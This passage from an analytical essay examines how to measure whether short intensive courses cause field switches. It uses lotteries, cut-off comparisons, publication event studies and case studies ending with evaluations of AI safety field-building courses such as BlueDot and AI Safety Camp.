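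The usual defence of lotteries is that an oversubscribed programme has to turn people away anyway, so a lottery changes who misses out but not how many. CeMENT had about 80 applicants for 40 to 50 places, and one earlier Mentoring cohort had more than 1,000 applicants for 150 places. This defence doesn't apply to a programme with room for every suitable applicant, where a lottery would mean refusing people just to create a comparison group.

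It is also incomplete, because a lottery can send a place to someone who will gain less from it. Athey and Palikot estimated how large that loss would be for Mentoring, counting how much sooner participants found a technology job during the study:

| Way of choosing participants | Months saved per participant |
|---|---|
| Applicants with the best prospects without mentoring | 2.3 |
| Random draw from all applicants | 2.2 |
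| Mentors' own choices | 3.3 |
| Applicants with the largest predicted benefit | 3.6 |

Choosing the applicants most likely to succeed worked hardly better than choosing at random. This gives little support to the claim that the best candidates should get the places if the aim is to change careers. The mentors' choices did beat a random draw by about a month, so replacing their judgement entirely with a lottery would have made results noticeably worse. These figures come from a statistical model that had to predict how mentoring would have affected applicants whom no mentor chose, and Athey and Palikot could not check those predictions directly.

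The actual study avoided most of that drawback by drawing lots only between each mentor's two favourites. Other programmes could admit their clear first choices, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the applicants in between, where selectors are least sure of their ranking. The result would then apply only to that middle group. CeMENT made its lottery easier on applicants by accepting more women than it rejected and letting those it rejected apply again, although the repeat applicants made the evaluation harder.

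Organisers of small programmes have a stronger objection, which is that they might learn very little from a lottery. They would need about 170 winners and 170 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in switching from 45% to 60%. A course with 25 places a year would take seven years to reach that number, and CeMENT took ten years to accumulate its 365 women. Organisers who plan to draw lots for only one year would be asking applicants to accept random selection for a result that will probably be inconclusive.

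## Applicants just above and just below the cut-off

Organisers who won't draw lots usually still score applicants and admit the highest scorers until places run out. If the cut-off is 70 out of 100, an applicant with 70 attends and one with 69 doesn't, though the first was hardly more likely to change fields to begin with. Regression discontinuity treats applicants this close to the cut-off almost as if a lottery had separated them. The NIH's week-long course in implementation science allowed a loose version of this comparison, between trainees and rejected applicants with roughly similar scores, but the full method makes much more use of the scores.

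### From scores to an estimate

Suppose the first invented course admits everyone who scores 70 or more, and each row of the table has the same number of applicants.

| Score | Admitted | Switched fields after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | no | 36% |
| 60–64 | no | 39% |
| 65–69 | no | 42% |
| 70–74 | yes | 60% |
| 75–79 | yes | 63% |
| 80–84 | yes | 66% |

Overall, 63% of the admitted applicants and 39% of the rejected ones switched, a gap of 24 points. Between the two rows next to the cut-off, the gap is 18 points. That still overstates the course's effect, because the switching rate rises by 3 points from each row to the next on both sides of the cut-off. Without the course, 45% of the applicants in the 70–74 row would probably have switched, so the course effect is 15 points. Researchers do much the same when they fit a line or gentle curve to the results on each side and measure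 the jump between the two at the cut-off.

The method fails if something other than admission changes abruptly at the cut-off. An interviewer who likes a candidate with 69 might raise her score to 70, and the group just above the cut-off would then contain the interviewers' favourites. This manipulation leaves too few applicants just below the cut-off and too many just above it, and researchers can test for that pattern. They also check traits that applicants had before the course, such as age, degree and earlier jobs. The course can't have changed these, so a jump at the cut-off suggests that the two groups already differed.

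Random errors in the scores don't spoil the comparison, because they make it more a matter of luck which side of the cut-off an applicant lands on. Selectors have their own reasons to care about reliable scores, and this issue comes up again with the MATS alignment fellowship.

Organisers rarely follow a cut-off exactly. They admit some applicants below it and reject some above it, and some admitted applicants decline their offers. As with the CeMENT lottery, researchers therefore compare all applicants just above the cut-off with all those just below it, whether or not they attended, and divide the jump in outcomes by the jump in attendance. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design.

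### Teach For America

Teach For America, a non-profit, recruits recent graduates to teach for two years in schools that serve poor communities. It first trains them in a five-week intensive course, but the teaching placement makes the whole programme far longer than that. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, asked whether taking part made people more likely to work in education afterwards. They surveyed the applicants from 2007, the first year the organisation ranked applicants by a single score, which was a weighted average of interview marks. Of those who replied, 1,023 had served and 1,277 had not.

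The organisation used the ranking as a guide until it had filled its places, without setting a cut-off in advance. Dobbie and Fryer therefore tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that best predicted who got an offer. Applicants just above it were 42 percentage points more likely to get an offer than those just below, and 36 points more likely to complete the two years. The gap in offers is well below 100 points because staff reviewed borderline applications a second time. The gap in completion is smaller still because about a fifth of people with offers declined them.

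Interviewers could hardly have moved favourites above the cut-off, because they scored applicants months before the organisation knew how many places it had. The scores also show no sign of bunching above the cut-off. Dobbie and Fryer checked 13 background traits and interview marks and found significant differences at the cut-off in two. Applicants just above it had slightly lower college grades and higher marks for critical thinking. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference. Commitment to the organisation's mission, which seems the trait most likely to predict a career in education, did not jump at the cut-off.

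Only 31% of applicants answered the survey, and those who had served answered more often than those who had not (40% against 27%). This would be a serious problem in an ordinary alumni comparison, but the response rate barely changed at the cut-off, so the applicants being compared were about equally likely to reply.

The table gives the results one to two years after the placement would have ended, in percentages and percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

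| Outcome | Served | Did not serve | Raw gap | Jump at the cut-off | Estimated effect of serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a school | 51.7 | 19.3 | 32.4 | 13.0 (4.6) | 36.5 (12.9) |
| Works in education | 62.2 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 15.4 (4.8) | 43.3 (13.3) |
| Interested in working in education in future | 60.4 | 50.3 | 10.1 | 5.8 (5.2) | 15.5 (13.8) |

Dividing the 15.4-point jump by the 36-point rise in service gives the estimate of 43 points. This is slightly larger than the raw gap, so there is no sign that selection inflated the raw gap. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69 points, so the true effect could be less than half the raw gap.

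Answers to a question about teachers' influence suggest these estimates may be too high. Applicants said whether they agreed that teachers can do little to make sure most students achieve. About 53% of those below the cut-off strongly disagreed, and Dobbie and Fryer estimate that serving raised this share by 65 percentage points, which would bring it to 118%. The share may have been lower among applicants near the cut-off, but some of the 65 points is probably noise. The employment estimates come from the same applicants and method.

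It is also unclear how many of these people had switched fields for good. Some may have kept the teaching jobs in which the programme had placed them, and the effect on wanting to work in education in future is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among applicants from 2003 to 2006, those who qualified for a place were still more likely to work in education up to five years after the placement, which is some evidence of a lasting effect. That evidence is weaker, because the organisation used different admission rules in those years and the applicants who qualified were about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey. The programme also combined five weeks of training with two years of paid work in a school, so the study cannot separate their effects.

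A cut-off gives much less precise estimates than a lottery. With 2,300 respondents, the standard error for working in education was 13 percentage points. A lottery among about 55 people would have been as precise, if every winner had served and no loser had. Fitting a trend on each side of the cut-off uses up much of the information in the data, and dividing by 0.36 nearly triples the error. Sample size is therefore a concern for the plan to use this design on alignment programmes.

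### Postdoctoral fellowships at the NIH

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied the method to fellowships that pay for research training after a doctorate. Their data cover all applications from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a rise of 20%, which implies about five publications without it. Ordinary regression gave a similar estimate to the comparison at the cut-off. The abstract gives no margin of error for this figure, and a more basic doubt is whether the NIH had a usable cut-off.

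Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that review scores alone did not decide who received these fellowships. They interviewed NIH staff and examined applications from 1996 to 2008. Outside reviewers scored the proposals, but staff at each NIH institute then weighed the best ones against the institute's research priorities, and the director made the final choice. About one application in eight received a decision that did not match its score.

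Exceptions alone don't rule out a fuzzy design. Teach For America made many exceptions near its cut-off, and the jump in offers was still large enough to use. A better objection is that Jacob and Lefgren's cut-offs may have been wrong. Institutes chose fellows in separate rounds within each year, but according to Heggeness and colleagues, Jacob and Lefgren modelled only the year and the institute. A single cut-off for the year could put some applicants on the wrong side of the one that applied to them. The exceptions are also likely to be concentrated among borderline applicants, on whom the method depends.

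Heggeness and colleagues instead matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar review scores. They estimate that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning a major independent NIH grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, with standard errors of about 1 point. The raw gap between funded and unfunded applicants was 8.2 points. When they first matched applicants exactly by institute and year, and then on score alone, the estimate was 1.0 point and not statistically significant.

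Matching, like the weighting that Azoulay and colleagues used, can't remove selection by staff on information the researchers didn't have. Heggeness and colleagues reply that the applicants were very alike and that the institutes couldn't see hidden differences either. But staff read whole applications, while the researchers had only scores and background records. As in the CeMENT study, the applicants were already in the field, so neither analysis measures field switches. Many unfunded applicants probably went on to similar posts paid for by a supervisor's grant, in which case both analyses compare one kind of postdoctoral training with another.

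### What rejection does to people

Applicants just below the cut-off have been rejected, unlike people who never had the chance to apply. If the rejection changes their careers, those careers no longer show what attendees would have done if the course had not existed.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch grant for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. The funder followed its ranking strictly, so nobody below the cut-off won. The table compares applicants one or two places above the cut-off with those one or two places below it.

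| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Applicants just below the cut-off entered the next competition less often than those just above it, though they were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Among people who applied, 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the near-misses succeeded. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap in mid-career grants. Publications and citations did not jump at the cut-off, so the winners don't seem to have pulled ahead by doing more or better research.

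Bol and colleagues suggest that applicants who narrowly missed out later applied less often because they were discouraged and had fewer resources. Winning may also have encouraged some people to apply again who otherwise wouldn't have. The data can't separate these explanations, because everyone near the cut-off had either won or lost.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, report a more encouraging result from the United States. They followed junior scientists who applied for the NIH's main research grant between 1990 and 2005. Of these, 561 narrowly won and 623 narrowly missed. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH's grant system over the next ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. But the near-misses who remained wrote better-cited papers. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited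 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

The near-misses may have learned from failure or tried harder because of it. Or the weaker ones may have given up, leaving a stronger group. Wang and colleagues tested this second explanation by removing narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-misses still did better than the remaining narrow winners.

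Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is conclusive. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, they repeated both analyses on 14 funding programmes run by six funders. They suggest that rejected applicants were more likely to apply again if their work was being cited, while winners applied again whether or not it was. Removing some weak winners would not make the two groups comparable. The advantage for near-misses appeared over five years but not over ten, and one of the paper's reviewers noted that it seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund. A selection effect therefore seems more likely than a benefit from failure.

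The Dutch result held up better, since winners in the new data also applied again more often. But the gap in later grants was much smaller. 20% of narrow winners and 18% of near-misses won one, a difference that chance could explain. Rejection probably puts some people off, to an extent that varies widely between programmes.

An evaluation of a course has the same problem if it compares only the alumni and near-misses who are in the field. If rejection drives out the less committed applicants, the remaining near-misses will look impressive and the course will look useless. The evaluator has to count everyone on both sides of the cut-off, including those who left.

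### Discouragement and rival courses

Suppose that, after an evaluator of the first invented course adjusts for the trend in scores, 60% of applicants just above the cut-off switch fields and 45% of near-misses would be expected to. The table shows how the estimate changes if rejection makes 5 of every 100 near-misses give up on switching, or if 20 of every 100 attend a rival course that also raises their chance of switching by 15 points.

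| What happens to the near-misses | Near-misses who switch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 15 |
| Rejection discourages 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 attend a rival course | 48 | 12 |
| Both | 43 | 17 |

A result of 15 could also arise if the two biases cancelled out. The evaluator can find out whether near-misses took rival courses by asking them what they did next. Discouragement is harder to observe, because people who gave up after a rejection may say, and believe, that they had lost interest anyway.

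The figure of 12 is still useful because it measures what this course adds when the other one exists. A funder deciding whether to keep the course may want exactly that number, provided the rival course has room for the people who would need it. The figure of 20 is harder to defend, because five of those points are harm the programme did to the people it rejected, which the comparison counts as a benefit to the people it admitted.

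That harm could outweigh the good in a very selective programme. If the invented course admits 100 people and rejects 400, it brings 15 people into the field and puts off 20, or 5 in every 100 rejected. The real loss would probably be smaller, since many applicants far below the cut-off were never likely to switch. But no comparison at the cut-off would reveal that loss. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might keep some who narrowly missed out from giving up.

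### The marginal applicant and the strongest one

A comparison at the cut-off estimates the effect on marginal applicants, the people who only just got in or only just missed. In a fuzzy design, the estimate covers only the marginal applicants whose attendance depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. It may not hold for the strongest applicants. Teach For America almost always accepted people with very high scores, so there were hardly any rejected applicants with similar scores to compare them with.

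Suppose a course has 100 attendees. Without the course, 80% of the strongest 50 would have switched fields, and with it 85% do. The other 50 respond like applicants near the cut-off, and their switching rate rises from 45% to 60%. The effect at the cut-off is then 15 percentage points, but the average effect across all attendees is 10.

The difference could also be in the opposite direction. The Polish mentoring helped mothers most, who had the poorer prospects, but among unpublished doctors the NIH training seemed to help graduates of the top medical schools most. Strong applicants may need a course less but be better able to use it.

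An organiser who is thinking of adding a few places needs the marginal effect, because the new attendees would come from just below the current cut-off. A funder who might close the course needs the average effect on everyone who attends. If 50 of the 100 attendees are strong applicants like those in the example, the marginal figure would overstate by half the loss from closing the course.

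## Dating a field switch from publication records

Comparing applicants around a cut-off requires the organisers' scores, which outsiders can rarely get. Publication records are easier to obtain. They cover both attendees and non-attendees, go back to before the course began, and don't depend on anyone answering a survey. They can also show whether a researcher was moving towards the new field before she applied. But an evaluator has to decide which papers belong to the new field, and papers appear long after the decisions that led to them.

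### Measuring a change of field

The simplest method uses topic codes, the labels a database attaches to each paper. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) uses OpenAlex, a large public catalogue of research, and divides time into two consecutive periods of equal length. A researcher switches to a topic if she publishes her first paper on it in the second period. The study examines how such switches depend on earlier co-authors who already worked on the topic. An evaluator of a course would want to match on these co-authorships too, because someone with three co-authors in the new field may well enter it without a course.

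Topic codes can be wrong, especially when software assigns them. In the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) ran the paper's abstract through a US National Library of Medicine program that suggests subject headings for biomedical texts. The paper is about scientists' willingness to change direction, but one of the headings the program returned was "Elasticity", meaning a material's ability to spring back into shape.

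Text similarity avoids fixed labels by comparing what two documents discuss. The measure Myers uses is:

similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

A topic's weight rises with how often it appears in a paper and falls with how common it is in the literature. Two papers therefore get a high score if they both often mention the same rarely studied virus, but not if they share only a common topic such as patients.

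A further method looks at which journals a researcher cites. Ryan Hill and colleagues use it in *The pivot penalty in research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. They count the references to each journal in her earlier papers and in her new one, treat the two sets of counts as vectors, and calculate how far apart the vectors point:

pivot = 1 − (old · new) / (length of old × length of new)

Suppose a physicist's earlier papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B 15 times and a biology journal, C, 20 times. The two vectors of citation counts have lengths 50 and 25, and only B appears in both, so the pivot is 1 − (40 × 15) / (50 × 25), or 0.52. The pivot ranges from 0, for a paper that cites journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for a paper that cites none of the old journals.

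An evaluator needs a rule to date a lasting switch from any of these measures. Suppose a chemist co-authors one neuroscience paper in 2019 to help a colleague with an analysis, then attends a neuroscience course in 2020. From 2022, most of her papers are in neuroscience. Her switch dates to 2019, before the course, if the first paper in a field counts, but to 2022 if most of her papers have to be in the field. An evaluator who tries several rules and reports only one could easily choose the answer, so it is better to set the rule before looking at the data.

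### How work fares far from a researcher's past

Hill and colleagues applied their measure to millions of papers and patents. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. This gap, which they call the pivot penalty, appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, so some of the penalty could be a selection effect. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied moves prompted by outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the retraction of papers a researcher had built on, and still found substantial penalties.

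In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the working paper's data and broad applicability but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern.

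The penalty makes some field switches hard to detect when evaluating a course. Hill and colleagues found that work involving a large pivot is also less likely to get published. An alumnus who spends two years trying to enter a field and publishes nothing there looks the same in the records as one who never tried. Counting only highly cited papers would miss even more of the people who moved.

Newcomers face a similar penalty before they have published much. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, though the paper calls the evidence suggestive. A course that introduces attendees to established researchers could help them get such letters, but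 applicants with these letters may also be stronger in ways the data do not capture. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, so an evaluator who treats a doctoral place as a lasting switch will include some people who later leave.

### The price of redirecting a scientist

If changing direction is difficult, a few weeks of teaching may not be enough to make someone do it. Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, using NIH calls for research on specified topics, which have funding set aside. His data contain about 20 million scientist-call pairs, and the scientist applied in roughly one pair in 1,800.

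Scientists mostly answered funding calls close to what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Money also mattered, but much less. Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to her past work. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives this as an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure but concludes that "the switching costs of science are large".

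One standard deviation is a small step, much smaller than a physicist's move into biology. Myers illustrates the scale with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The possible next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in the same species and a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus.

These figures suggest that a short course does not often redirect established scientists who weren't already considering a move. They are weaker evidence about students, who don't yet have a laboratory full of instruments that can cost over $100,000 each. Unlike a grant, a course can also teach methods and introduce colleagues, which makes moving easier.

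If people switch fields when the benefit they expect outweighs the difficulty of switching, a course that makes switching slightly easier changes the outcome only for those who had almost decided to switch. Such people will probably have read about the field, and perhaps met someone who works in it, before they apply, as Benzer had before the phage course. So early interest in a field does not prove that an attendee would have switched anyway, and the people a course converts may be very hard to distinguish from those who were already committed.

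### An event study of a course

An event study lines up people's records around the date of an event and follows them year by year before and after it. For a course, the evaluator could calculate the share of each person's papers that are in the new field each year. She would then compare attendees with non-attendees who had the same old field, career stage and number of papers, and the same share of papers in the new field several years before the course.

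The table gives an invented example. Year 0 is the year of the course, and the shares are averages in percent.

| Year | Attendees | Matched people | Gap | Gap relative to year −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −14 |
| −2 | 12 | 5 | 7 | −7 |
| −1 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 0 | 28 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 | 36 | 8 | 28 | 14 |
| 2 | 44 | 9 | 35 | 21 |
| 3 | 52 | 10 | 42 | 28 |

Researchers usually plot the last column. If the two groups would have changed in parallel without the course, the values in that column should be about zero in every year before the course, and any later rise would measure the course effect.

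The gap was already growing by 7 points a year before anyone attended the course, and it kept growing at exactly that rate afterward. The attendees were already moving into the field, and nothing in the table indicates that the course sped them up. An evaluator who compared only the averages, 7 points in the three years before the course and 35 in the three years after it, would miss this trend and estimate an effect of 28 points.

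The table also doesn't rule out a course effect. Moves into a field eventually level off, because nobody can write more than 100% of their papers in it. If the gap would have levelled off at 30 points without the course, the course caused 12 of the 42 points in year 3. The records can't show where the gap would have levelled off, so the evaluator has to assume a value.

She could instead match attendees with people whose share had also risen from 4% to 20% before year 0. This comparison is better, but some of those people will have written only one paper in the new field, as a favour to a colleague, as the chemist did in 2019. Their share will then fall, so the course would look effective even if it had no effect.

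An early rise can also be hard to detect in a small course. If 25 attendees publish two papers each per year, each year's share is based on only 50 papers. The standard error on the 12% in year −2 is then at least 4.6 points, so the 7-point gap would not be statistically significant. An evaluator might report that attendees and matched people followed the same path before the course, when she had too few papers to detect the difference.

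*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) applies a similar method to US academics, lining up their publications around the year they got tenure. Their publication rates shift at tenure. None of the study's several comparison groups shows the same shift, including graduates of similar doctoral programmes who joined government laboratories and staff at the same universities whose jobs could not lead to tenure. The paper still warns against a causal reading, because people who enter the tenure track are a selected group. An event study of a course needs more caution, because universities largely determine when someone comes up for tenure, while people choose to attend a course when they are thinking of moving.

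### Papers appear long after decisions

In the invented example, the rise was visible before the course, but publication lag can hide such a rise. Suppose a physicist decides in January 2022 to move into biology and begins a project that June. She hears about a biology course in the autumn, applies in December and attends in July 2023. Her publications before the course are all in physics, and her first biology paper comes out in December 2023, five months after it. If most attendees were like her, the event study would show no gap before the course and a rise straight after it, which is the pattern evaluators hope to see.

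A rise in attendees' publications in the new field before the course is good evidence that they were already moving into it, but the absence of a rise is only weak evidence that they were not. If papers in the field usually take 18 months from the start of a project to publication, most of those that appear in the first year after a two-week course report work that began before it. A sudden jump in that year should therefore make an evaluator more doubtful that the course caused the switch.

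Other records are closer to the decision:

| Record | What it can date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and emails | First enquiries about the field | Few survive, and mostly those of people who became well known |
| Applications for courses, degrees and fellowships | A serious attempt to enter | Applicants have a reason to overstate their commitment |
| Grant proposals | A specific project in the field | Many newcomers cannot yet apply for grants |
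| Preprints | A finished piece of work | They avoid the wait for a journal but not the time spent on the research |
| Published papers | A successful piece of work | They appear latest and omit failed attempts |

Myers used grant applications partly because earlier studies of how scientists move between fields relied on publications, and so could observe only the moves that succeeded. His data also include scientists who proposed work in a new direction but were not funded. Publications can also date a move too late. Stent's letter and fellowship application date his move to before the phage course, while his papers would place it afterwards.

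Earlier records help establish that someone had decided to move, but the comparison group matters more. People who lost an admission lottery applied in the same year as the winners, and their papers would take equally long to appear. If both groups' shares rise together, the earlier decision explains the rise, but publication lag can't explain a larger rise among attendees.

### The conference that Hurricane Isaac stopped

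Sometimes an event is cancelled after people have arranged to attend. In late August 2012, the American Political Science Association had to cancel its annual meeting because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It gave less than 48 hours' notice, according to The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm*. The participants had already chosen to go, so their interest in the meeting can't explain what they failed to do afterwards.

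Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the cancellation to study whether meeting in person leads academics to work together. Their data cover 17,467 academics, and their method, difference-in-differences, works as follows:

1. Measure how the likelihood of co-authoring with another participant changed after 2012 among people due at the cancelled meeting.
2. Measure the same change among participants in conferences that went ahead.
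3. Subtract the second change from the first.

Cancelling the meeting reduced an individual's likelihood of co-authoring an article with another participant by 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that, in the version the three economists presented to the Royal Economic Society, people due at the meeting were expected to produce 624 joint papers but published 548, a shortfall of 12%. Academics at distant institutions whose research was closely related lost the most, perhaps because they had few other chances to meet.

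The calculation assumes that co-authorship would have changed in parallel in the two groups if the meeting had taken place. This assumption is easier to accept here than for a course, because the hurricane was unrelated to whether political scientists were about to collaborate less.

Campos and colleagues provide good evidence that even a few days together can change whom people work with. They did not measure whether anyone changed fields, which is a much larger step than writing a paper with a new colleague. The 16% fall is also from a low starting rate, since any two people at a large conference are unlikely to write a paper together.

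A course cancelled after admissions would provide a similar test of field switches. The admitted applicants would make a better comparison group than near-misses, because selectors had chosen them and they had not experienced a rejection. The pandemic stopped many events in 2020, but it also disrupted laboratories, hiring and travel, so a cohort that lost its course that year would differ from earlier cohorts in many other ways.

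### Publication studies of people who attended

No bibliometric study of summer-school attendees appears to isolate the effect of a course on field switches. The closest study covers research seminars for people already in computer science. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) linked guest lists from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to a database of 1.5 million computer science publications. It compared people who attended the centre's seminars with other groups, including people who had declined an invitation.

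They paid special attention to seminars whose participants had seldom worked together, because new collaborations would be easier to credit to the event. They found these seminars by looking for guest lists that overlapped little with the participants of any established conference. They saw no lasting rise in collaboration and concluded that single events of this kind don't significantly change the co-author network.

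Staudt and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the hurricane study, so the two results may not conflict. They matched people by name and found a matching author for only 72% of invitees, and some of those matches were probably the wrong person. The invitees were already far more central in the publication network than most authors, so they may have had less to gain from another meeting. The comparison with people who declined is also subject to selection, because invitees' existing links partly predicted who accepted.

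Other publication studies measure different outcomes. *Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024) compares the citations and collaboration of researchers in a long-running programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, with those of a control group. *The Leiden/ESA Astrophysics Program for Summer Students (LEAPS)* (2026) counts at least 25 peer-reviewed papers from a ten-week programme in which students carry out research projects. These show that the projects were productive, but they are little evidence of whether the students became astronomers. An event study that included those papers would record a jump in astronomy papers even if every student had then gone back to another subject.

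*USEQIP* (2026) reports on a summer school in quantum information science for undergraduates. Of 198 alumni from 2018 to 2025, 36 answered a survey, and 18 of the 33 respondents who had finished their undergraduate degrees were still in the field. The organisers also used public online profiles to find out what alumni were doing. They could do the same for rejected applicants with little more than a list of names.

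## Short alignment courses: BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and ML4Good

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, is a young field, and most people who could contribute to it work on something else. Organisations therefore run courses to recruit them. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes teaching materials that encourage newcomers to join, as well as work with other disciplines.

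Organisers usually say "AI safety" rather than "alignment", a narrower term that leaves out policy and some other work on the dangers of AI. ARENA's full-time course lasts five weeks, and ML4Good's lasts eight days. BlueDot's course and AI Safety Camp are part-time, so they are not intensive in the sense used here, but their evaluations go further in trying to separate people who switched fields because of the course from those who were already switching. BlueDot used application forms for this. Applicants complete them before the course, and they are much closer to the decision to switch than a published paper is.

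### Sorting alumni by their stated plans

In 2022 the second run of AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course of readings and group discussions, attracted 450 applications. The organisers made 342 offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that now runs the course, later judged from the CVs, experience and career plans on the application forms that 18 of those 342 people (5%) had already been working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and found 123 (36%) working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

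BlueDot had no comparison group, so it sorted the 105 by what they had written on the forms. Of these, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot credits the course with bringing the 20 into the field, and says it helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

The course cost about £150,000, or £440 for each of 342 students. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 added workers, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The second figure may still be too low, because BlueDot first writes in its analysis that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, but then counts all of them in its conclusion. If "most" means 11, the cost is nearly £14,000 for each of them.

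The course can't have changed what people wrote before it began, so this sorting is better than counting every alumnus. It would have placed Gunther Stent correctly, since he had already won a fellowship for his move when he took the phage course. But the 20 are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the course effect.

Some of the 20 would probably have moved into AI safety without the course. They had no career plans in the field in early 2022, but they were interested enough to apply. Their plans could have changed over the next two years anyway, especially as the field got more attention. ChatGPT came out that November, and by January 2024 far more people were paying attention to the dangers of AI.

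Some of the 85 may have needed the course, because many people want to enter a field and never find a way in. Applicants competing for a place also have a reason to sound committed, so the 85 may include people who were only mildly interested.

To estimate the effect, BlueDot would need to know how many people in each group moved and how many would have moved without the course. In the table below, only the 85 and the 20 are real numbers, and the rest are invented. The table leaves out the 18 people who already worked in the field.

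| Plans on entry | People | Moved after the course | Would have moved anyway | Course effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to work in AI safety | 200 | 85 | 70 | 15 |
| No such plans | 124 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 324 | 105 | 80 | 25 |

Here the course added 25 workers at about £6,000 each, and most of them had already said they wanted to enter the field. If 40 of the 200 would have moved anyway, instead of 70, the course would have added 55 workers at about £2,700 each. The result depends mainly on the group that BlueDot doesn't count, because that group is much larger.

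BlueDot mostly claims that its course helped the 85 move sooner. Alumni described finding roles sooner, but BlueDot did not convert their answers into months. If the course brought each of these moves forward by three months, it added about 21 years of work to the field, slightly more than the other 20 people do in one year. That would be a substantial benefit, and a strict count of converts would leave it out.

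The organisers also had little idea who had taken the course in 2022. They didn't know whether students did the readings, and most group leaders ignored the form for reporting attendance. Some of the 123 may have received an offer and then attended very little. BlueDot now records attendance and has participants tick off each reading, which will show how much of the course each person took. Estimating the course's effect by comparing diligent students with absent ones would still be a mistake, because the keenest people are likely to attend most.

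Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the topic, so "you'll never know the counterfactual" for the steps they take afterwards. That is true of any single alumnus, but an evaluator with a good enough comparison group can estimate the course's average effect.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants who received no offer as a comparison group, looking them up online as it did the alumni. The comparison would have been rough, because selectors had thought these applicants less suitable and there were so few of them. If about a quarter of them had entered the field, the study would have needed a gap of around 14 percentage points between the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A lottery for the last places would have dealt with the difference in suitability, and places were scarce in 2022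 because BlueDot was struggling to find enough people to lead discussions.

### Using research experience instead of plans

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into teams that each work on a research project with a mentor and write up the results. In 2024 its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, concluded that the camp's main contribution was to add researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. A few weeks seemed too short to make anyone a more productive researcher in the long term.

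Holton and Yagudin traced the publications of 101 participants in three online AI Safety Camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the participants, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

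They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them towards alignment research when they were already heading that way. The first four are 17% of those who replied but 1.6% of everyone who attended. The lower figure would be correct if the camp had not been pivotal for anyone who didn't reply.

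Holton and Yagudin gave most weight to the 7.9% figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that future camps would convert between 5% and 10% of participants. That range is too narrow, because with eight cases among 101 people, chance alone produces a 70% interval of about 5% to 11%, and that interval doesn't account for mistakes about who needed the camp.

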